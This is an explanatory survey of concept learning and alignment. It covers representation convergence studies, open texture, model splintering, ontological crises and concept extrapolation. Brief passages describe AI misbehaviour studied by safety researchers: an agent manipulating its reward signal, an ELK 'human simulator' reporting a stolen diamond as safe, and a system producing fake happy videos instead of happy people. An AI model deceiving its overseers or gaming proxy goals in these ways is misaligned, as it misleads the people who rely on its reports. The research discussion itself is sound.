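The theorem allows for small errors. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side comes up more often in each batch. If every bias is equally likely, the majority sides match about 98% of the time, so either batch nearly determines the majority side. The bias explains everything the batches have in common, so it must nearly determine the majority side too, and it does unless the coin is almost fair.

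The theorem is less helpful for the tank problem. Suppose two cameras photograph the same clearing. Each photograph shows whether a tank is there and whether the sun is out, so any latent that explains what the photographs share must determine both. Both concepts are then available, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer the tank concept.

The translation can also be arbitrarily complicated. If Bob's latent is the first photograph, working out from it whether the photograph contains a tank is the original classification problem. Some pairs of observations also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity that each observation determines on its own accounts for all the statistical dependence between them.

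*Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of Wentworth's research programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from his mathematical description of those abstractions. Proofs can clarify the description, but only experiments can show whether real networks and people fit it.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known experimental case for convergence. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the models are supposedly recovering the reality behind them.

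"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and a bias toward simple solutions narrows the choice further.

They also prove convergence in an idealized world, for networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. In such a network, the similarity between two observations a and b approaches

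ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. If cars and roads occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is ln 4, or about 1.39, whether the network learns from pictures or from words.

This requires every picture and every sentence to correspond to exactly one event, but real captions don't. Huh and colleagues admit that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that two models can't converge on information that only one of them receives.

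### Measuring similarity

A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a position in space. The positions in two networks aren't directly comparable, so researchers compare the relationships between inputs. Huh and colleagues' main measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs.

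For example, suppose two models place six pictures along a line, and k is 1.

| Picture | Position in model A | Nearest picture in A | Position in model B | Nearest picture in B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | wolf | 0 | wolf | yes |
| Wolf | 1 | dog | 1 | dog | yes |
| Lizard | 5 | snake | 8 | fern | no |
| Snake | 6 | lizard | 5 | lizard | yes |
| Fern | 12 | moss | 9 | lizard | no |
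| Moss | 13 | fern | 11 | fern | yes |

Four of the six neighbours match, so the score is 0.67. For n pictures, two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.2 here. With k = 5, every picture would have all the others as neighbours, and any two models would score 1. The score therefore depends on k and n as well as on the models.

Other measures also use the distances. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, then correlates the two sets of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' full tables of similarities between inputs.

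Huh and colleagues used their measure to compare 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. Better language models also matched vision models more closely on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. But with k = 10, the highest score was 0.16, so fewer than two of every ten neighbours matched. The researchers leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

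### Do models resemble each other?

Several groups retested the hypothesis in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that some similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance. Deeper networks also score higher by chance, because they have more pairs of layers to compare and researchers usually report the best pair.

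Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeating the comparison many times. They counted only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

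Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement is coarse. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make. When they raised the number of image–caption pairs from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's and a language model's nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one neighbour in ten to about one in 125.

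Some of this drop was to be expected, because the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Agreement was stable when k, the number of neighbours, grew in proportion to the data. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large sets, so the test was not impossibly strict. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on reasoning benchmarks, and that their agreement with vision models has levelled off.

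*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models agree on which items are related but much less on how far apart they are. One test gave a shared neighbour only about 37% credit if its distance differed by 10% between the two models, which reduced the score to 39% of its original level. The paper also found agreement on a global structure, the shortest network of links that connects all the items.

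Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of all these conclusions. They calculate that about 88% of the links shared in You and colleagues' global test join an item to its nearest neighbour, so that test mostly repeats the local one. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85), and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, the trend kept its direction. They consider global convergence an open question.

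*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that the link between similarity and performance appears only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap. The safest conclusion is that different models share broad categories, so they are more likely to have the concept "vehicle" in common than a subtle distinction between kinds of vehicle.

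A learner that asks about cases where its models disagree benefits from convergence only if the models converge on the intended concept. Shah and colleagues' ensembles converged on a shortcut instead.

### Do models resemble people?

Testing whether models represent human concepts requires human data, because two models can resemble each other without resembling us. In a common test, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. For a model, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar representations and treat the third as the model's answer. Random guessing would match the human answer a third of the time.

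In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used this test with three kinds of picture set and scored models against the majority answer. Some sets contained three very different things, others contained three things from the same category, and the rest tested the boundary between categories.

| Pictures | Models before extra training | Agreement among people |
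|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | 89% |

The models did well at category boundaries, which many of them had learned from labelled photographs. They did much worse at broader relationships, and the weakest was barely better than chance. One model put lizards close to plants and fruit because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Two versions of Gemini, which learn from text as well as images, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

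This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that models share coarse structure, because the two groups use "coarse" differently. Koepke and colleagues use it for grouping cars with other cars, while Muttenthaler and colleagues use it for relations between categories, such as whether a lizard belongs with a dog or with a fern. Both results are consistent with models that learn everyday categories well but handle the relations between them less reliably.

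Size alone doesn't seem to fix this. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger models trained on the ImageNet photograph collection classified images more accurately but didn't consistently match people's similarity judgments better.

Results for language models are similarly mixed. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' ratings matched people's closely outside the sensory and motor domains, but less well within them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, apparently because it had also learned from images. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reported more positive results. When language models inferred concepts from context, the resulting representations predicted human judgements and matched patterns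 of brain activity.

### Can a simple rule read the concept out?

A model can contain a concept that has little effect on its similarity judgements. In the 2022 study, researchers trained a linear transformation, which can only rescale and combine a model's existing numbers, to match people's odd-one-out choices. The transformed representations agreed with people much better, including on images the researchers had held back from training. The models must therefore already have encoded much of the information that people use, but given it too little weight.

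*Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for categories in two early language models, BERT and ELMo, without specifying them in advance. It trained a classifier on a simple yes/no task and forced it to divide its answers into subclasses. Some subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person, but others, such as a split between large and small numbers, were not among the standard human categories for the task.

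This helps with realizability, because a learner that applies simple rules to the model's representation has every readable concept in its hypothesis class. That includes unintended concepts such as brightness, so if the labelled examples show tanks only in sunshine, the learner may still learn to detect brightness instead of tanks.

### Does the learner prefer the intended concept?

Suppose a model represents each photograph with two numbers, one for brightness (from 0 to 10) and one for whether it shows a tank (0 or 1), so both concepts can be read exactly from the representation. A person labels a bright photograph of a tank, (10, 1), "yes" and a dark photograph of a wood with no tank, (0, 0), "no". The learner gives each new photograph the label of the nearest example. A photograph of a tank in dim light, (0, 1), is 10 units from the "yes" example and 1 unit from the "no" example, so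 the learner labels it "no".

If we multiply the tank number by 20, the dim tank is still 10 units from the "yes" but is now 20 units from the "no", so the learner answers correctly. It also answers correctly for a bright empty wood. The representation contains the same information as before, but the learner learns a different concept because the geometry has changed.

Muttenthaler and colleagues made a similar change to real models. They fitted a linear transformation of one large vision model to a small set of human odd-one-out choices. They then used the adjusted model to produce judgements on a much larger set of pictures, and trained other models to match those judgements. The retraining moved lizards closer to other animals in the models' representations. On sets of very different things, the retrained models matched the majority human answer 66–69% of the time. That is higher than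 the agreement among individual people, because a majority answer is less noisy than one person's.

The researchers then tested generalization directly by giving each model only one labelled example per class. The extra training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. One model's accuracy on a set of pet photographs rose 2.7-fold. The retrained models also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as new kinds of the same animal.

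This is the most direct evidence that resembling people helps a learner choose the concept they meant. It only partly supports the hope that nobody has to put the concept there, because the researchers deliberately added the human judgements that produced the improvement. The tests also didn't include a shortcut that fit every label as well as the intended concept did. Shah and colleagues' networks failed a test that included such a shortcut. Those networks had learned from scratch, so a model with broad pretraining might do better, but a good score on an odd-one-out test doesn't establish that.

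### The human origin of the data

Even where models resemble each other and us, the resemblance may come from the people who chose what to photograph, wrote the captions and selected the training sets, rather than from a shared reality. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want systems that reason like people, which could also push their models towards human-like representations.

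*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but finds no good reason to think they are converging on something more fundamental than the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further, arguing that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test rules out similarity that would appear with randomly matched captions, but it can't separate the world's influence from that of the people who described it.

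For some purposes, this doesn't matter. If a designer wants a model to learn "tank", training it on captions written by people can help. One commenter on Wentworth's post argues that to predict an English caption, a model essentially has to understand the picture in English-language concepts.

The objection is more serious for a system that learns mostly from physical sensors or from its own experiments. If human data caused the convergence, such a system might develop quite different concepts, and results from today's image and language models would be a poor guide to it. Wentworth's original plan would help settle this. He proposed simulating a physical system in detail, calculating which information affects distant parts of it, and checking whether people recognize the resulting summaries. Researchers could then train different learners in the simulation, without human captions, and see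 whether they find the same summaries.

### From objects to values

Most of these experiments are about objects and words, while the safety problem is largely about goals. Wentworth's hypothesis covers what he calls the inputs to human values, which are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. A learner could share our concepts of a person and pain without sharing our view of how much pain is worth accepting to save a life.

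Another commenter on his post doubts that natural abstractions include values. A concept is easy to learn from the world if it depends mainly on the thing it describes, which is more plausible for "trees" than for "justice". Ideas of justice probably also depend on human social instincts, which are complicated and reflect accidents of evolution. A learner that studied only the physical world might never arrive at those ideas.

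The same commenter points out that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. What people consider just affects laws, votes and wars, so a model that predicts human behaviour has to account for it. Language models therefore probably represent human ideas of justice in some form. But that representation, like any model of people's labels, would include their systematic mistakes, so the concept could be perfectly readable from the model and still differ from what a person means when she asks for a just outcome.

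An odd-one-out test that used moral cases instead of pictures would show how closely a model's judgments of moral similarity match ours. To find out which values the model tends to learn, researchers would also need to train it on examples that fit both the intended goal and a simpler one, then test it on new cases where the two goals conflict.

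## When the intended concept has no settled meaning in a new situation

Learning theory usually assumes that the intended concept has a correct label for every input, but people's concepts have gaps, inputs for which "yes" and "no" both fit everything the person meant. A richer hypothesis class or a better search can't find the correct label for these inputs, because the person hasn't decided on one yet.

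### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this feature of ordinary words. His examples, as Zeifert recounts in *Rethinking Hart*, include a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears, and radioactive gold. Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat, but grows to an enormous size or comes back to life after dying. Waismann thought we would hesitate over what to call it, because nobody considers such cases when learning the word "cat".

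He was arguing against verificationism, which ties a statement's meaning to the possibility of verifying it. As Margalit summarizes the argument in *Open Texture*, we can't envisage every possible situation, so no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all of them, and nobody can conclusively verify a sentence that contains such a term.

Open texture is different from ordinary vagueness. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* distinguishes the two by whether more accurate rules would help. If people disagree about which cats are kittens, a rule that kittens are under six months old will settle it. That rule doesn't help with the gigantic cat, and a rule about size would still leave the case of the resurrected cat unsettled.

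*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* finds that Waismann didn't satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, a distinction that matters a lot for learners that ask questions. A learner that can't tell whether an animal behind a closed door is a cat lacks a fact, and opening the door will supply it. If the animal is in plain view and three metres tall, the learner may already have every relevant fact and still not know whether it is a cat. Even then, a DNA test might settle the question for someone who uses "cat" strictly for a biological species.

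### Vehicles in the park

In a lecture published in 1958, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park (the passage appears in Harvard's *Legal Theory*). Hart says the rule plainly covers a car, but wonders about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concludes that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. Lawmakers can't avoid the penumbra by giving up general words because, as Hart explains in his chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a large society can't give each person separate directions for every occasion. Anyone who trains a learner from examples likewise can't give it separate directions for every situation.

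Suppose a learner knows that the park authority forbids cars, motorcycles and lorries, and allows pedestrians and dogs. The rules "has wheels" and "has an engine" both fit, but only the first forbids bicycles, so the learner asks whether bicycles are allowed. If the authority only ever wanted to keep out engine noise, its answer reveals an intention it already had. But if it also cares about safety and easy access, and has never weighed these aims against each other, its answer is a new decision, though the learner receives the same one-word reply.

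*No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) recounts how Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, asked about a military truck from the Second World War set on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck has wheels and an engine, so both of the learner's rules forbid it and the learner doesn't ask. Yet the authority might welcome a memorial, or might never have considered one. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reports that Fuller insisted the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. A designer doesn't need to accept that claim, because the truck example is enough to show that a learner can't identify the settled core just by checking that its hypotheses agree.

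### Features that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term "model splintering" in 2020 for what happens when a concept or goal breaks down in a new model of the world. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a change in conditions so large that definitions and concepts stop being valid.

One of Armstrong's examples is a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow. Bleggs are blue, furry eggs that do. If a system's goal is to count rubes, it could score each object by

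α · red + β · smooth + γ · cube + δ · dark,

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the four weights add up to 1. Every choice of weights gives an ordinary rube a score of 1 and an ordinary blegg a score of 0. Now a furry red cube arrives that doesn't glow. Its score is 1 − β, which is 1 if texture has no weight, 0 if texture has all of it, and 0.75 if the weights are equal.

The question of whether this object is a rube may still have a definite answer. If the factory wants rubes for the palladium inside them, someone can cut the object open to check for it. But if people have only used "rube" for objects that had all the features together, the question may have no answer. Armstrong separates preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves underdefined. More feedback can fill in the first kind, but for the second kind the system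 also needs a way to resolve the ambiguity.

In Armstrong's definition, a new model splinters a goal when the goal has at least two natural extensions that agree on the old cases and disagree on the new ones. Without the word "natural", any new object would splinter the goal, because "count the red objects except that one" also agrees with all the old cases. Armstrong suggests measuring naturalness by simplicity, which brings back the problem of choosing a language for measuring simplicity. Simple extensions can also be wrong. One reader pointed out that if the factory manager keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors, the sorting machine should leave them alone.

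A concept can splinter unnoticed when a system's model of the world changes in small steps. Suppose a system can detect only colour, and it keeps counting red objects as it moves from training to a wider world. When it then gets a sensor for shape, counting red objects still looks like the natural continuation of its current goal. But if it used the new sensor on its original training objects, it would find that all the red ones were cubes, so the person could have meant cubes. Armstrong concludes that a system should compare each new model with the one from training, rather than with the latest extension of that model.

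### A new model of the world

In the factory, the old features still exist but stop occurring together. A new theory can also replace the features themselves. Armstrong mentions "total rest mass", which has one meaning in Newton's physics but more than one in special relativity. Suppose a system must keep a sealed box's total mass at 1 kilogram, and the hydrogen inside fuses into helium without any energy escaping. The rest masses of the particles now add up to about 7 grams less, but the mass of the whole box is unchanged. A designer working from Newton's theory would have had no reason to say whether she meant the sum of the particles' masses or the mass of the box.

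De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what an agent should do in this situation. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. An agent whose goal assigns a value to each state in its old ontology can't evaluate anything in a new one until it translates the goal. De Blanc considers defining the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which don't change when its model does. He rejects this because designers care about the outside world, and an agent that values a signal may try to manipulate it.

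His alternative is a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state it might correspond to. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts. To find φ, he also uses a map ψ from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair that minimizes

Σₓ KL(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' predictions of the next state after action x, and A₀ and A₁ are their predictions of what the agent will observe. The first term is small if the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model makes directly. The second term is the same test in reverse, and the last two are small if the models nearly agree about observations.

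De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and whose goal is to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right and detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of a simple search gave the matches below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the old location 3.

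| New location | Matching old location | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal is harder because the old location 3 was both third from the left and second from the right, and these are different places in the longer corridor. The map sends the agent to location 4, the second from the right, because that makes the two models' predictions match best. A programmer who had been counting from the left would have wanted location 3. One who had never distinguished the two descriptions would have to choose between them, and neither model determines which she would pick.

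De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models that share the same sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large ones.

### What a person's concepts point to

De Blanc's programmer writes her goal into the agent's first model, but a system that learns a person's goals also has to deal with that person's model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables, things they infer rather than observe, such as trees and other people's happiness. A person wants strangers to actually be happy, even if she will never find out whether they are. But she may also want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a system that serves her values should do.

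The pointers problem is to determine which things, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the variables in a person's model. A system that uses her model directly may make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the variables she cares about. When the conditions for a natural latent hold, a translation must exist. Wentworth expects "tree" to survive a change of model because trees are a real, repeating pattern, but "ghost" probably won't.

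Even when what an AI's model represents can be translated into a person's terms, the AI can learn the wrong thing from her answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and answers a person's questions about it. A "direct translator" reports in her terms what the AI's model represents about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what she would conclude from the camera footage. They give the same answers whenever she can tell what happened. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator says it is gone and the human simulator says it is safe.

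The direct translator is clearly right about the theft, because "the diamond is in the vault" has a settled meaning there. Christiano and colleagues contrast the theft with a case in which someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years. The translator could report every replacement accurately without settling whether it is still the same diamond. The simulator could predict what the human would say, but she would still have to decide whether to count it as the same diamond.

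The task of matching a learned model's contents to human concepts is called "ontology identification". For Soares's diamond-making system, which adopts a physics in which atoms are not basic, the task is mostly to find a translation. Somebody has to extend the concept to deal with the replaced atoms.

### Concept extrapolation

*Concept Extrapolation* (2023) uses its title term to mean carrying a learned concept past the point where it splinters, and calls this value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or preference. The paper describes continued learning after deployment as essential because new situations keep arriving.

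Armstrong and colleagues tested their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), on a video game called CoinRun. An agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate goals, which matched "get the coin" and "go right". It could pursue the average of the two, or show a person a picture of success under each and ask which was right.

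| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

Each figure comes from 50,000 levels, so the differences aren't just due to which levels came up, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE generates the two goals. Even with the right goal, the agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

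The more important limitation is that CoinRun's designers wanted the coin all along. The person's one-bit answer revealed an existing intention, so CoinRun tests whether a system can recover a settled concept from ambiguous training. The same is true of HappyFaces, an image benchmark for concept extrapolation. Its labelled pictures show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD", and its unlabelled pictures include all four combinations. An algorithm has to find both the facial expression and the text as possible meanings, but nobody has to invent a new meaning for either.

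A later version, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), trains a group of concepts to disagree on new inputs, much as DivDis does, but they are meant to agree on inputs where the original features still occur together. A designer can keep the whole group as a measure of uncertainty instead of using a few labels to pick one concept. This makes more sense when the person has no answer yet, but the group would look the same whether she lacked an answer or simply hadn't given it.

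### Can a learner extend a concept without knowing what people value?

Alex Flint and others argue that a fully automatic method for extending concepts, with a safety guarantee, would be implausibly powerful. They define an automated ontology identifier as a procedure that takes a predictive model of the world and a set of easy cases that people can label perfectly. It must produce a reporter that never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that outputs "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set.

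Such a procedure could be applied repeatedly, because each new "yes" is certain to be correct and can join the easy set. If it never gets stuck, it eventually answers every case correctly, including those that people can't understand. Flint's group thinks this would require knowledge of human values, and asks where that knowledge could have come from, since the original labels concerned only plain factual questions.

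They illustrate the worry with a robot surgeon that turns a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog's organs all look normal, but it will starve because it can't live on any food on Earth. A diamond mirrored the same way is as good as before. Moving or rotating either one is harmless. The learner has to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to tell that mirroring makes "healthy" false but leaves "the diamond is in the vault" true.

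The example supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. Almost anyone who learned that the dog would starve would object to the surgery, so a good description of the consequences might be enough. The example shows that labels for easy cases can leave out a value people already have, but not that their concept of health is unsettled.

Critics also object to the repeated procedure. Two possible worlds can contain the same easy cases and labels but require opposite answers to a new case. A learner that must never wrongly answer "yes" then has to answer "no" in both, so requiring progress every time assumes that the data already contain the answers. Flint's group replies that a similar argument would seem to rule out ordinary learning, and that the repeated steps might only extract information that was present from the start.

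A reporter can also keep gaining new cases forever without learning to judge harder ones. Suppose it judges whether short essays are about astrology, and each round lets it ignore one more blank space at the end. It handles new cases every round, but the essays never get harder. Even a small error rate can also accumulate over many rounds. If each round has an independent 0.1% chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of avoiding all errors over 1,000 rounds is only about 37%.

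Another objection is that the definition should have excluded cases where the meaning depends on human values. The argument begins with questions that have objective answers, but its surprising conclusion concerns these cases. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in them, and a planner could choose only plans for which the answer is a clear "yes". Flint's group responds that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of values, as the mirrored dog suggests. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility, but their argument gives reason to doubt any promise of both safety and unlimited extension from a narrow set of labels.

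### What a correct answer can mean

The simplest response to a gap is to ask the person to decide what the concept means in the new case. Neither label is correct until she answers, and then the correct label is the one consistent with her decision, provided she understood the consequences and had the authority to decide. A shopper has the authority to settle what she meant by "a warm sweater", but one visitor can't settle the park rule for everybody.

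Asking for a decision differs from measuring a fact, and a learner should use the answer differently. If six out of ten people say that electric scooters are vehicles, there is no hidden truth that a larger sample would reveal. The order of the questions may also matter. An authority that first hears about a silent scooter for disabled visitors could adopt a different rule from one that first hears about teenagers racing. The learner's choice of questions then helps shape the concept, so choosing the question with the highest expected information gain is not neutral. The learner also shouldn't treat the answer as proof of what the authority originally meant. If the authority allows bicycles as a compromise, that doesn't establish that it always cared only about engines.

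A learner can act only where the concept clearly applies and report any other case as open. In Kosoy's framework for ambiguous labels, "yes or no" would be the correct answer in such a case, and a confident "yes" would be a mistake. An agent can also avoid unsettled situations, for example by never building a creature whose moral status nobody can determine. But refusing to decide also has consequences. Keeping an ambulance outside the park gate until the authority meets has the same effect as applying the ban.

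When the system has to act, it can keep several extensions and look for an action that does reasonably well under each. The action it chooses depends on how it combines them. Armstrong considers a system trained on videos of happy people, which could learn to make people happy or to make such videos. Suppose one unit of effort makes one person happy or produces ten fake videos, and the system has 100 units. If it maximizes the average of the two counts, it spends all 100 units on videos, producing 1,000 of them and making nobody happy. If it maximizes the sum of their logarithms, as Armstrong suggests, it spends 50 units on each, making 50 people happy and producing 500 videos. Averaging worked better in CoinRun because an agent can often collect the coin and still reach the right-hand end of the level.

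This approach defines a good action as one that is acceptable on every extension the system considers, so it also needs a kind of realizability. If the person would eventually choose an extension the system didn't consider, an action acceptable on all those it did consider may still be bad by her standards.

The remaining option is to defer. Christiano and colleagues hope that AI systems can keep people safe while those people become wiser, and leave the hardest questions about what they want to their future selves. "Correct" then means whatever those people would conclude after good reflection. This requires a settled enough idea of safety today, and some way to tell reflection from manipulation. Christiano and colleagues argue that the first requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.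 Deferring also works only for decisions that can wait. A wiser answer will come too late if the system has already done something irreversible, such as replacing every dog with its mirror image.
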